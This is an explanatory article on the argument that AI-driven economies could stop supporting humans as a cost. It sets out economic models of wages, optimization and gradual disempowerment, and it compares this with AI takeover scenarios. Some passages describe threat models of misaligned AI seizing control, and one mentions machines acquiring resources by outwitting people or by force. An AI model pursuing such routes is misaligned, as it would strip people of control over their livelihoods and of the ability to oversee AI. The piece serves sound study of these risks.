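# Economic pressure to eliminate humans as a cost in AI-driven economies

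## The argument in outline

Some economists and AI safety researchers worry that an economy in which artificial intelligence does most of the work would stop supporting people, simply because supporting them costs something. The worry concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do. People in such a world would still need food, housing, energy and medical care, but they would no longer produce anything that machines could not produce more cheaply. Their needs would become a cost with no income to set against it, and firms and states that compete with one another try to shed costs. Researchers usually discuss the idea under the heading of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture by steps, without a sudden AI takeover. The economic part can stand on its own, and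 it runs roughly like this:

1. People use scarce resources. The land, energy and materials that keep them alive could serve some other purpose.
2. Economies have supported people largely because firms and governments needed their work and their spending.
3. AI removes that need.
4. Anyone who goes on paying for people then bears a cost that rivals avoid.
5. Those rivals gain ground, so support for people shrinks unless a rule, an owner or a preference protects it.
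6. Nothing halts the shrinking at the level that keeps people alive.

No step is absurd, but several are open to dispute. The argument depends heavily on the word "largely" in step 2. Parents feed infants, and states pay pensions to people who will never work again, so usefulness cannot be the only reason people are fed. A defender of the argument will answer that working people pay for both groups, and that no society has yet had to manage without workers. That is true, so step 2 has never been tested directly.

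Step 3 is a forecast, and forecasters disagree about it. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself going without any people, would more likely than not arrive within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied that 20 years was the earliest that sounded plausible. Cotra also called full self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggested weaker ones, such as how many people a given population of AIs would need. The weaker milestones matter more here because an economy might need a hundred thousand technicians and still have no use for everybody else.

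### Two bakeries

As an example, two bakeries on the same street each have $1,000 a day left after paying for flour. Each pays four bakers $150 apiece, $600 in all, and the owner keeps the other $400. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, is therefore 60%. Each baker spends about $80 of the $150 on food, rent, heating and the doctor. This is the baker's upkeep, the resources it takes to keep a person alive.

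Now a manufacturer offers a machine that does all the baking and costs $100 a day to run. The second bakery installs it, dismisses its bakers and cuts its prices, which lowers its revenue by $400 a day. Its owner still ends the day with $500, more than before. The owner of the first bakery is fond of the bakers and keeps them on, but has to match the new prices to keep customers. The bakery's revenue falls to $600 a day, all of which goes to wages. The owner can work for nothing, dismiss the bakers or close. Actors who bear extra costs tend to lose ground to rivals who do not, and this tendency, called competitive pressure, operates here even though nobody wishes the bakers harm.

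Suppose the first owner also lets a retired baker live rent-free in the room above the shop. A second machine in that room would earn $50 a day, and that forgone $50 is the room's opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use. If better machines could earn $500 a day in the same space, housing the baker would cost ten times as much, even though his needs hadn't changed. So it isn't enough to reply that people's needs are modest and stay the same, because the cost of meeting them depends on what else the resources could do.

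All three of the protections in step 5 could exist on this street. The town could require every bakery to support its former staff, so that neither gains by dropping them. The bakers could own the building or a share in the machine. Customers could pay extra for bread kneaded by a person. In a real town, the dismissed bakers would also look for other jobs, and most displaced workers in the past have found them. The argument applies only when a comparable machine undercuts them in those jobs too, which is why it starts from AGI rather than any single invention.

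*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for the United States that serve as a national version of the bakery's books: labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. The spending figure is close to the roughly 68% in the 2025 national accounts. The labour figure depends on what is counted. Employees' wages and benefits come to a little over half of GDP, and the share gets near 60% only when an estimate for the work of the self-employed is added. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes such an estimate in its series for businesses outside farming, and it reported a labour share of about 54% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 60% figure is therefore now on the high side. Most of the decline came before the current generation of AI, so it is poor evidence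 that step 3 has begun.

The labour share measures how much of the economy's income people earn by working, while consumer spending measures how much of its output they buy, whether with wages, pensions, benefits or dividends. Shopkeepers depend on that 68% as demand, but to someone who wants the steel and electricity used to meet that demand for data centres instead, it is the cost of supporting people, most of it far beyond what they need to survive.

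### Jobs, influence, existence

Writers on this subject often conflate three conclusions: that people lose their jobs, that they lose their influence, and that they cease to exist. These conclusions rest on different parts of the argument.

Job loss requires the fewest assumptions. It follows if AI does the work more cheaply than people (half of step 3, since people might still matter as customers) and if employers who keep human staff lose out to those who don't (step 4, applied to payrolls). Job loss doesn't by itself imply hunger, because people without jobs can live on savings, rental income, shares or a public pension, as many already do.

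The argument for loss of influence requires a fairly strong form of step 2: people have had a say because others needed them, and they lose it when they are no longer needed. Striking gives workers leverage only while someone needs their work, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to states that no longer depend on their citizens' taxes. This outcome depends little on scarcity, since people could lose all their influence and still live comfortably, as well-kept pets do.

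The conclusion that humans will go extinct depends on all six steps. Resources must stay scarce enough that someone wants the share people use. Every protection must fail everywhere and keep failing. The decline must also continue until no one is left, even when feeding the remaining people has become a negligible expense. A single community with enough farmland, and a title to it that others respect, would make the conclusion literally false. Of the three conclusions, extinction is the one that gives the argument its urgency, but it is also much the hardest to establish.

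Loss of control and extinction may also be years apart. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away. He put extinction ten to twenty years away, because robots that can do physical work are hard to build. If that ordering is right, people would lose the means of defending their support well before anyone withdrew it. Mowshowitz accepts the distinction and describes the loss of control as the moment when humanity has essentially no way out.

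### How it differs from an AI takeover

The better-known argument that AI could cause human extinction attributes the danger to misaligned AI, a system whose goals differ from what its owners or users want. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that systems far above that level will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and that building such a system with the wrong goals would be lethal.

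The machine in the bakery story has no goal except baking. According to Mowshowitz, gradual disempowerment does not require AIs to be misaligned, disobey or misunderstand their instructions, revolt, or collude. The argument also applies to an obedient system that maximizes profit for its owner. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same point in an interview with Wiblin in August 2025. He said that people could solve the alignment problem, in the sense of building AIs that faithfully follow their operators' goals, and still lose control of the future.

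Technical work on making AI obedient would not be enough to prevent this outcome, even if it succeeded. One reply to the argument is that if AIs obey their owners, some person or government could decide to keep paying for people, and the machines would carry out the decision. This reply would not work if the threat were a hostile superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded similarly to Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that people will own the AIs and therefore control them.

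Mowshowitz answers that many owners will let their systems act autonomously because that is more efficient, and that these owners will outcompete those who refuse. This is a fair answer if competition is as fierce as assumed in step 4, but one can reasonably doubt that it is. Plenty of owners today accept lower returns for the sake of control, family or sentiment, and not all of them go bankrupt. The disagreement is about how far owners can depart from the most efficient choice and still survive competition, and it comes up again at nearly every step.

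### Where the argument came from

The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites an earlier account of a similar ending, Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), in which humanity goes out "with a whimper". Christiano's story still involved misaligned AI. A year later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorted dangerous scenarios into two tiers and listed economic displacement of humans as a separate condition. The first tier contains the deployment of misaligned AI that humanity can no longer stop. The second contains four "hazardous social conditions": economic displacement, unsafe development races, human enfeeblement and the breakdown of honest discussion about the risk.

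People get what they need from others largely by offering something in return. If machines and the firms that run them can get everything they need from each other, people have little to bargain with, whether for food or for safety precautions. Critch and Krueger described this kind of economic displacement as something that might happen, to show researchers what to work against, and said explicitly that they were not predicting it.

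Kulveit and colleagues turned the sketch into a full argument and presented a version of it in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. They make six claims. (1) Large systems such as governments and economies now serve human preferences fairly well, but not automatically. (2) They do so because people influence them through deliberate acts like voting and shopping, and because they run on human labour and thought. (3) If the systems came to rely less on people, both kinds of control would weaken. (4) Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. (5) The systems affect one another, so a company can use its economic power to change policy, and the new policy can increase that power. (6) If the systems drift away from human interests together, people would likely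 lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even become unable to keep themselves alive.

Claims 2 and 3 are close to steps 2 and 3 of the outline. Claim 5 is an important addition because it addresses the obvious suggestion that voters would legislate the problem away. In claim 6, disempowerment is "likely", while failure to survive "may" come with enough of it. Kulveit and colleagues are more confident about lost influence than about extinction, which fits their argument because extinction takes more steps.

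In their chapter on the economy, they expect AI to differ from earlier automation. Looms and tractors replaced people at certain tasks, and people moved to others. AI competes for cognitive work in general, including any new tasks that appear, so there may be no other work to move to. They expect firms to switch to AI quickly, and not only because of price. Firms can copy a trained system at once, while a new worker takes years to educate. Regulation also adapts slowly. And once students and employers expect human skills to lose value, they invest less in them, which helps cause the loss they expected.

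The chapter then distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people hold a shrinking share of wealth and power, but their living standards stay the same or even rise, and they can live very pleasantly, at least for a time. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards step 6, and job loss alone isn't enough to show that relative disempowerment will become absolute. That requires a further argument about scarcity.

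### Who takes it seriously in 2026

The idea reached a general audience on 19 October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was his top concern. Landymore (2026) relayed the report the next day in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. The public discussion is mainly about influence. Landymore wrote mostly about people who let AI do their thinking, and treated the version in which firms that keep human staff go out of business as the more extreme one.

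The most alarmed researchers go further. Wilbin reports that Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, by any cause, so the figure is not the probability that economic competition starves everyone. Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, finds the risk compelling despite having argued for years that people should hand more decisions to algorithms, which often predict better than human experts. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks AI is still too unreliable for a sudden takeover and worries more about the slow rebuilding of human work around it.

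Some critics reject warnings of an AI apocalypse altogether. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that such talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. A person could fully accept this complaint about priorities and still think the six steps sound. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) is more cautious, and points out that Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable for their scenario. It also cites an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies where workers had moved from operating processes by hand to supervising automated systems. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills that the work required. Those companies still needed their staff, so the report is evidence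 of how AI is changing jobs now, but hardly any evidence of what employers would do with people they had no use for.

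## How optimization treats people who do not serve its objective

An optimizer is any process that makes some quantity, its objective, as large or as small as possible. A program that searches for the shortest driving route fits this definition exactly. A firm that maximizes profit fits it roughly, as would a planner who allocated a whole country's resources at once. Step 1 of the outline is that people use resources that could serve some other purpose. This is harmless by itself, but it becomes a threat to people once an optimizer chooses how those resources are used. The simplest case is a single planner whose objective leaves people out.

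### A hundred units of energy

Suppose a planner divides 100 units of energy between machines and people. The machines have diminishing returns. Their output equals the square root of the energy they receive, so 25 units of energy yield 5 units of output and 100 yield 10. The planner's objective is to maximize output, and nothing people do with their energy, including staying alive, adds to it.

Output is highest when the machines get every unit. Moving one unit to people would lower output from 10 to about 9.95, a loss of about 0.5%. Reserving 5 units for people would lower it to about 9.75, a loss of roughly 2.5%. The planner still gives people nothing, because nothing in its objective offsets even these small losses.

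Economists call the 0.05 the shadow price of energy. A shadow price is the amount by which the objective would rise if the optimizer had one more unit of a scarce resource. No money changes hands, but it works like a price because a use gets energy only if the first unit there would raise the objective by at least that much. If m is the machines' energy, giving them one more unit adds about 1/(2√m) to output, which is 0.05 when m is 100 and more when m is smaller, while giving people one more unit adds zero.

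An optimizer usually shifts a resource between two uses until the last unit is worth the same in each. Here, a unit of energy is always worth at least 0.05 in the machines and zero elsewhere, so the two values never become equal, and the planner keeps moving energy to the machines until people have none left. Economists call this a corner solution because the optimum lies at the edge of the possible range rather than inside it.

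The planner gives people energy only if their work is worth enough. Suppose each unit of energy they receive adds 0.06 to output through their labour. This is above the threshold of 0.05, so the best division gives them about 31 units, almost a third of the total. If each unit adds only 0.05, they get nothing. The planner is equally indifferent to people in both cases, but a fall of one sixth in the value of their work eliminates their entire share. A long history of well-fed workers is therefore weak evidence of how such a planner would treat people whose work it no longer needed.

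A planner that cares about people a little might add 0.01 times the natural logarithm of people's energy to its objective. The logarithm is a standard way to represent something that matters enormously to those who have almost none of it and less to those who have plenty. At the optimum, one more unit of energy is worth the same in either use, so 0.01/h = 1/(2√m), where h is people's energy. People get about 0.2 units, which reduces output by a tenth of one percent but may be less than they need to live. If survival takes 5 units, the weight on people would have to be about 0.26, some 26 times as large. The shape of the term matters too. If the planner valued people's energy at a flat 0.01 per unit, they would still get nothing, because 0.01 is less than 0.05.

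Technical progress can raise or lower people's allotment. With 10,000 units of energy to divide instead of 100, a planner with the same slight concern for people gives them 2 units instead of 0.2. But if machines become ten times as productive, the shadow price rises to 0.5 and people's allotment falls to 0.02, although the planner cares about them exactly as much as before. A fixed rule that reserves 5 units for people would protect them from this drop. Better machines would then increase the output the planner could gain by trimming the reserve, but keeping it whole would still reduce output by the same 2.5%.

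### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a general problem with optimization in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on an essay by the technologist Jaron Lanier. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, he wrote, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

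An optimizer often, but not always, pushes a variable missing from its objective to an extreme. This happens when changing the variable frees something the objective can use. The planner's objective also omits the colour of the machines' casings, but the planner has no reason to change it because repainting them frees no energy. The extreme can also be high. A planner whose objective doesn't penalize waste heat, for example, will produce a great deal of it.

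In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this pattern mathematically, using a model in which a person cares about several features of the world and a robot's objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. The robot keeps increasing the features in its objective for as long as it can.

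Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the list ends at its minimum. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed feature, and do better by its own measure. The process would then not have settled down. The planner with 100 units is a case of this theorem, with one listed feature, one missing feature and a minimum of zero.

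Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result is unsurprising and needn't be bad, since a minimum can be perfectly comfortable. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it must be bad. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each feature matters less and less, relative to the resources it takes, as the world gets more of it. If at least one missing feature can also fall low enough, then optimizing any incomplete list, however carefully the person chose it, eventually pushes their well-being below any given level.

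"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the recommender is told to maximize only revenue and engagement, it raises the total at first. But it keeps diverting resources from diversity and well-being, and if those end at zero, the other two reach about 7.1 each and the total is about 14. In the paper's simulations, the total eventually fell whichever two features the designer listed, but anyone who judged the system by its early results would have approved of it.

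The theorems assume that one robot pursues fixed instructions forever and nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions helps. If the robot must hold constant the features its instructions omit, any gain in the features they include is a real gain. Reserving energy for people is such a rule. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments should similarly reserve some decisions for slow human deliberation, because institutions that treat deliberation as an inefficiency will eliminate it. His evidence is a simulation, which shows that the process is coherent but gives little indication of how fast it would happen.

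The person can also revise the list at regular intervals to name whatever matters most at that point. Things can then improve at each step, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or obstruct the revisions. Legislatures do a clumsy version of this in real economies when they tax pollution or ban child labour, which changes what is most profitable. But firms lobby against such revisions, which is the obstruction the model rules out, and AI may well shorten the time available for making them.

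*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimizes. It also connects the problem to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party hires another whose incentives differ. Economists have studied such mismatches for decades, but many would still object to modelling an economy as a robot with a list.

### What an economy is for

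In standard economic theory, the planner with 100 units has the wrong objective, because human consumption is the purpose of an economy and production is a means to it. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) summarizes the convention that humans are agents who consume, while machines are objects that absorb investment. Investment makes sense because it allows more consumption later, and output that nobody will ever consume, directly or indirectly, is worth nothing.

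The result changes if the planner instead maximizes people's satisfaction, measured as the logarithm of the machines' output plus the logarithm of the energy people use directly. With the same machines, the optimum then gives people about 67 units of energy and the machines 33. The earlier planner left people with nothing because it was maximizing a quantity that economists would not accept as a measure of welfare.

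Another part of the objection is that real economies have no planner minimizing total cost. Firms minimize their own costs. The bakery owner in the earlier example pays for flour, wages and power, but not for a pensioner's groceries, which are revenue to the grocer. A firm has good reason to cut staff it doesn't need, but none to get rid of customers. If someone warns that "the economy" will eliminate people as a cost, it is reasonable to ask who pays for those people and whether the payer could save anything by eliminating them.

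This objection defeats the crudest version of the argument, in which a machine economy eliminates humans as a cost. It does not defeat a narrower version, because markets also leave people out, in a different way. Under textbook conditions, such as perfect competition and no pollution, a market divides resources just as a planner would who maximized a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction, with larger weights for those who start with more to spend. These weights play the same role as the 0.01 in the energy example. Someone with no wage, property, benefits or help from others has a weight of zero and receives nothing, although no one chose that outcome. Consumption can therefore be the purpose of the economy in general even though a particular penniless person's consumption has no influence on how it divides resources.

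Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, retells a parable that shows how this could happen. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to the coconut groves. Then machines take over the coconuts as well, and the workers earn nothing. The owners want 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day each, which comes to 200 items, while the machines could produce 10,000. Feeding the workers equally well would take another 2,000. Instead the machines stand idle and the workers have no money for food. (They could go back to fishing for themselves, as long as they can still reach the sea.)

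The parable supports the economists' point, because production on the island follows demand and no one set out to save on the workers' meals. It also shows that people can go hungry even without scarcity. The workers' hunger doesn't count as demand because they can't pay.

### Who has the money and what they want

A market would therefore treat people roughly as the indifferent planner does if they lost their purchasing power and whoever gained it wanted things that left them out. On the island, the owners have all the purchasing power, but they soon have all they want. If they wanted rockets, the machines would be busy building them, and the workers would also have to compete for land and fuel. The economy would still be serving ten people. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the essay to which Russell was responding, compares talk of serving AI to telling labourers that their pyramid served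 a god when it served an elite. If Lanier is right, the outcome to fear is extreme inequality, which could kill most people but not everyone.

In *Feeding the Beast*, Leggett (2021) argues that corporate capitalism is already a machine with its own goal, the highest possible return to capital. Limited liability lets investors pool their money while risking only what they put in, so most of them care only about the return. Company law requires managers to put shareholder value first, and employees who press for other priorities risk their jobs. Competition then directs capital to the companies that earn the most. According to Leggett, the resulting system values human life only where the return depends on it. States protect human welfare, but very imperfectly, and companies can buy influence over regulation.

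That exception corresponds to the worker who is worth 0.06 per unit of energy. The account is recognizable as a description of what companies reward, but it overstates how tightly the law binds managers. American courts, for example, give directors wide discretion over what serves shareholders in the long run. The account also leaves out the people who receive the return to capital. If one of them is a retired teacher with a pension fund, the machine's earnings still pay for human consumption.

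The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, tries to close this gap. He supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the intended goals, that governments do little except support markets, and that technology has almost reached its limits. Firms in this world tend to grow as fast as they can, and they grow out of the earnings they keep. For all firms together, he writes these as:

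retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Depreciation covers the upkeep of the machines. The other three deductions are the main ways money reaches people: workers receive wages, owners receive dividends and interest, and taxes fund pensions and benefits. All of this human income reduces retained earnings. A firm with no staff, output of 100, depreciation of 20, taxes of 10 and dividends of 30 keeps 40. If it stops paying dividends, it keeps 70.

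Pueyo expects competition to favour the firms that keep the most of what they earn. Wages would fall to what workers need to survive and work, or to zero if machines are cheaper. He doesn't assume that machines will be cheaper, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while computers need scarce ones. Payments to owners would also fall to zero, because firms with no effective owner, or owned by other firms, would outcompete those that make such payments. People who still drew profits would be "parasitic" on systems more capable than themselves. Parasites in nature survive by reproducing intensively, and he sees no equivalent strategy for shareholders. The remaining demand would come from firms buying equipment to grow, and he thinks this growth would serve no purpose.

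This is an answer to who bears the cost. If every firm trims its own three deductions, the economy's total spending on people can fall without anyone trying to minimize it. But the step about owners is weak, because shareholders can vote for dividends and replace managers who refuse to pay them, and a firm that never intends to pay will struggle to raise money from outsiders. Pueyo replies that firms already shape what people want and could weaken investors' desire for payouts, as some now persuade employees to identify with the company. That is possible, but the persuasion would have to be very effective. His assumptions about government are also extreme, and he presents the whole argument as a thought experiment with vast uncertainty.

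When firms all cut their payments to people, they also shrink the market for each other's goods, because workers spend their wages on what other firms sell. Imas works through a case in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. When labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, output falls from 100 to about 52, even though the machines could make far more. Investment could make up for the lost spending, but it would have to take up more than half of output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. He doubts that output would actually shrink, because he expects the change to be gradual, the rich to find new things to want and governments to step in. He adds that people could suffer badly even if the economy kept growing.

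Korinek, by contrast, rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs people to buy its goods. He models humans and machines as economically alike because both supply work and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Machines need electricity and chips as people need food, so machines could produce for other machines indefinitely. How much each side gets depends on who controls resources, and especially on who owns those in fixed supply, such as land. The possible outcomes range from machines receiving just enough to keep running while people get everything else, to people receiving just enough to survive while machines get the rest.

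Imas and Korinek disagree less than it seems, because Imas considers money going to people who already have enough, while Korinek considers it going to entities that never have enough. The indifferent planner resembles Korinek's case, and *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) suggests several ways machines could come to hold the money. They might start with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive and more patient than people. They might also take it outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek's model shows that a machine economy is possible, but not that any of these routes is likely. Today, machines legally own nothing. Firms own the machines, and people own most of the firms, directly or through funds.

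### Aiming for enough

If the problem comes from maximizing a single quantity, one remedy is to stop maximizing it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, drawing on post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy nations. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too, and that "the opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself".

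Whether growth is that dangerous as an objective depends on how it is measured. Most of GDP in the United States is household spending, so an AI that maximized this year's GDP would have little reason to starve consumers. But GDP counts a dollar of bread and a dollar of computer chips equally. An AI maximizing GDP over several decades would prefer the chips whenever they led to more output later, and people would again receive only what made them useful.

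O'Neill and colleagues recommend satisficing, or aiming for enough, instead of optimizing. By their definition, a satisficer must meet several thresholds at once rather than merely stop early, and it can't make up for missing one by exceeding another. It also takes no single goal to an extreme. Their guide is economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks the minimum people need and whose outer ring marks the most the planet can bear.

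The energy example shows why that care is necessary. A planner who wants output of 9.7 and no more needs only about 94 units for the machines, which leaves almost 6, but nothing requires the planner to give them to people rather than leave them unused. If a separate threshold guarantees people 5 units, both demands fit within the 100. But if the output threshold rises to 9.8, the machines alone need 96, and the two thresholds conflict. Neither can substitute for the other, so someone has to decide which to lower. Satisficing is an improvement because someone has to decide openly how to treat people, but the decision can still go against them.

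Competitive pressure is a larger problem, because the restraint has to bind every serious rival. O'Neill and colleagues accept this, and would turn the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies or place AI development under national or international control. They would also cap the energy that data centres may use. In the example, capping the machines at 95 units leaves 5 for people, just as reserving 5 would, but people still have to obtain them. Markets allocate by ability to pay, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, so a cap does not help someone with no income. Their programme therefore also includes a universal basic income or free public services, and a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one.

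## When human work earns less than human upkeep

The planner with 100 units of energy gave people a share only if their work was worth more than what machines could do with the same energy. People in a market face a similar test. Those who live only on what they earn from work need at least a subsistence wage, which is just enough to cover their upkeep. AI could push them below that line even if their work were still useful, by making it worth less than their food and rent. Economists have modeled this possibility, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things stay scarce.

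### A hundred times more workers

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a formula that most economics students meet in their first years, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b determine how strongly output responds to labour and to capital. Under competition the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds. A firm that paid less would lose its workers to rivals, and a firm that paid more would lose money on the last person it hired. In this formula the marginal product is:

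wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Suppose capital receives a third of income and labour two thirds (b = 1/3 and a = 2/3). The wage then depends on the cube root of capital per worker. AGI counts as extra labour because by definition it can do whatever a worker can. If it multiplies the labour supply by 100 while the stock of factories, roads and tools stays the same, each worker has a hundredth of the capital, and the wage falls to about 22% of its former level. A baker who made $150 a day would then make $32, far less than the $80 needed for upkeep. A sevenfold increase in the labour supply would be enough to push the wage below $80.

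Output meanwhile rises about 22-fold, and wages still make up two thirds of it. But 99 of every 100 workers are now machines, whose wages go to their owners, so people earn less than 1% of output by working.

If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage returns to its starting level. Barnett's short-run worry is that AGI workers could arrive much faster than the capital they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take decades of planning and permits. He concedes that AGI would also help to build that capital and would speed up invention, which raises A and with it the wage. He thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years after AGI.

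His long-run argument adds an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Let labour's exponent be 0.6, capital's 0.3 and land's 0.1. If labour and capital both grow 100-fold on the same land, the wage falls to about 63% of its former level, and the baker gets $95. It would take growth of about 540-fold to bring the baker down to $80. With a land exponent of 0.05 it would take nearly 300,000-fold. Better technology works in the other direction, and a 58% improvement would cancel the effect of the 100-fold expansion. So the decline can be very slow if land matters as little as it does in today's economy. (The formula assumes that land's share of income never changes. If nothing can stand in for land, its share will rise as it gets scarcer, and wages will fall faster.)

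Barnett expects that technological progress will eventually fail to keep wages above the cost of human upkeep, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing for the very distant future but is little help in predicting wages this century, and Barnett believes the limits are far off.

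AGI also changes how far wages can fall. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth repeatedly drove wages down to subsistence. They didn't stay below that level for long, because hungry people died or had fewer children, which made labour scarce again. If a machine can do the same work on less energy than a human body uses, wages can settle at the cost of the machine's upkeep, and nothing would bring them back up to human subsistence.

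Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are his own judgements rather than outputs of the model. They also take into account laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human service, and a period in which people don't yet trust AI to manage things. He stresses that he is not forecasting starvation, since people could live on investments, welfare or charity.

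Nine months later, Barnett returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They still expect full automation to make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level", but give no new odds. They emphasize how rich people would become from other sources of income, a claim that needs separate examination. Their company, Mechanize, aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in this being good news.

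### What has to be scarce

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out more generally when full automation lowers wages. He defines full automation as machines being able to make everything people consume, with inputs that cost less than human labour does now. In nearly every model, output then becomes much larger and labour's share of it much smaller. The wage is that share of output divided among the workers, so it can rise or fall.

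In one of his examples, output equals (√K + √L)², leaving out technology. Machines can produce without people, but people still add to what the machines do. With one unit each of capital and labour, output is 4 and the worker earns 2. If capital rises to 100 units, output is 121 and the worker earns 11. The labour share falls from 50% to 9% while the wage rises more than fivefold, so a collapsing labour share does not by itself imply poverty.

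If machines and people are instead perfect substitutes, meaning that one can always replace the other at a fixed ratio, extra machines no longer help the worker. Whether they harm the worker depends on returns to scale, or how output changes when all labour and capital double. The table shows Trammell's results for the case where all capital is alike.

| When labour and capital both double | People still complement machines somewhat | Machines replace people at a fixed ratio |
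|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wage may rise or fall | Wage falls |
| Output doubles | Wage rises | Wage may rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wage rises | Wage rises |

Barnett's long-run forecast belongs in the top right-hand cell. Trammell doubts that the top row describes the present economy, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources, but he limits this doubt to conditions not too far from today's. In a comment under his post, someone who appears to be Barnett agrees that the top row depends on conditions further from today's, but calls those conditions fairly plausible. They disagree about how likely those conditions are, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

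Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land, which may be more worrying because it could happen sooner. A construction firm, for example, can buy an excavator with a cab or one that drives itself. If the self-driving kind becomes much more productive, investors stop paying for cabs, and people are left with fewer and worse tools. Suppose one sector of an economy uses only machines, and in another people work with capital that earns a third of that sector's income. If the machine-only sector becomes 100 times as productive, so much capital moves there that the wage falls to a tenth of what it was. Technology that helps human workers would have to make them ten times as productive just to keep the wage from falling.

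### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people will always have something to offer because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner, even if the partner is better at making everything. In the bakery example, suppose there is one machine, which can make 100 loaves or 20 cakes in an hour, and one baker, who can make 10 loaves or 1 cake. In the time it takes to make one loaf, the machine could make a fifth of a cake and the baker could make a tenth. The baker therefore has the lower opportunity cost for loaves, and so the comparative advantage in them.

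The shop needs 10 loaves an hour and can sell all the cakes it makes. The machine can make 20 cakes an hour if the baker makes the loaves, but only 18 if it has to make the loaves too. Hiring the baker therefore adds two cakes an hour. If each cake brings in $6 after ingredients, the owner can afford to pay the baker up to $96 for an eight-hour day, which covers the baker's $80 upkeep.

But at $6 a cake, a machine that costs $100 a day to run could earn $960 a day, so other people will buy machines too. As more cakes reach the market, the price falls to about 63 cents, where a machine earns only enough to cover its running cost. The baker still has a comparative advantage in loaves and still saves the shop two cakes an hour, but the cakes saved each day are now worth only $10 in total.

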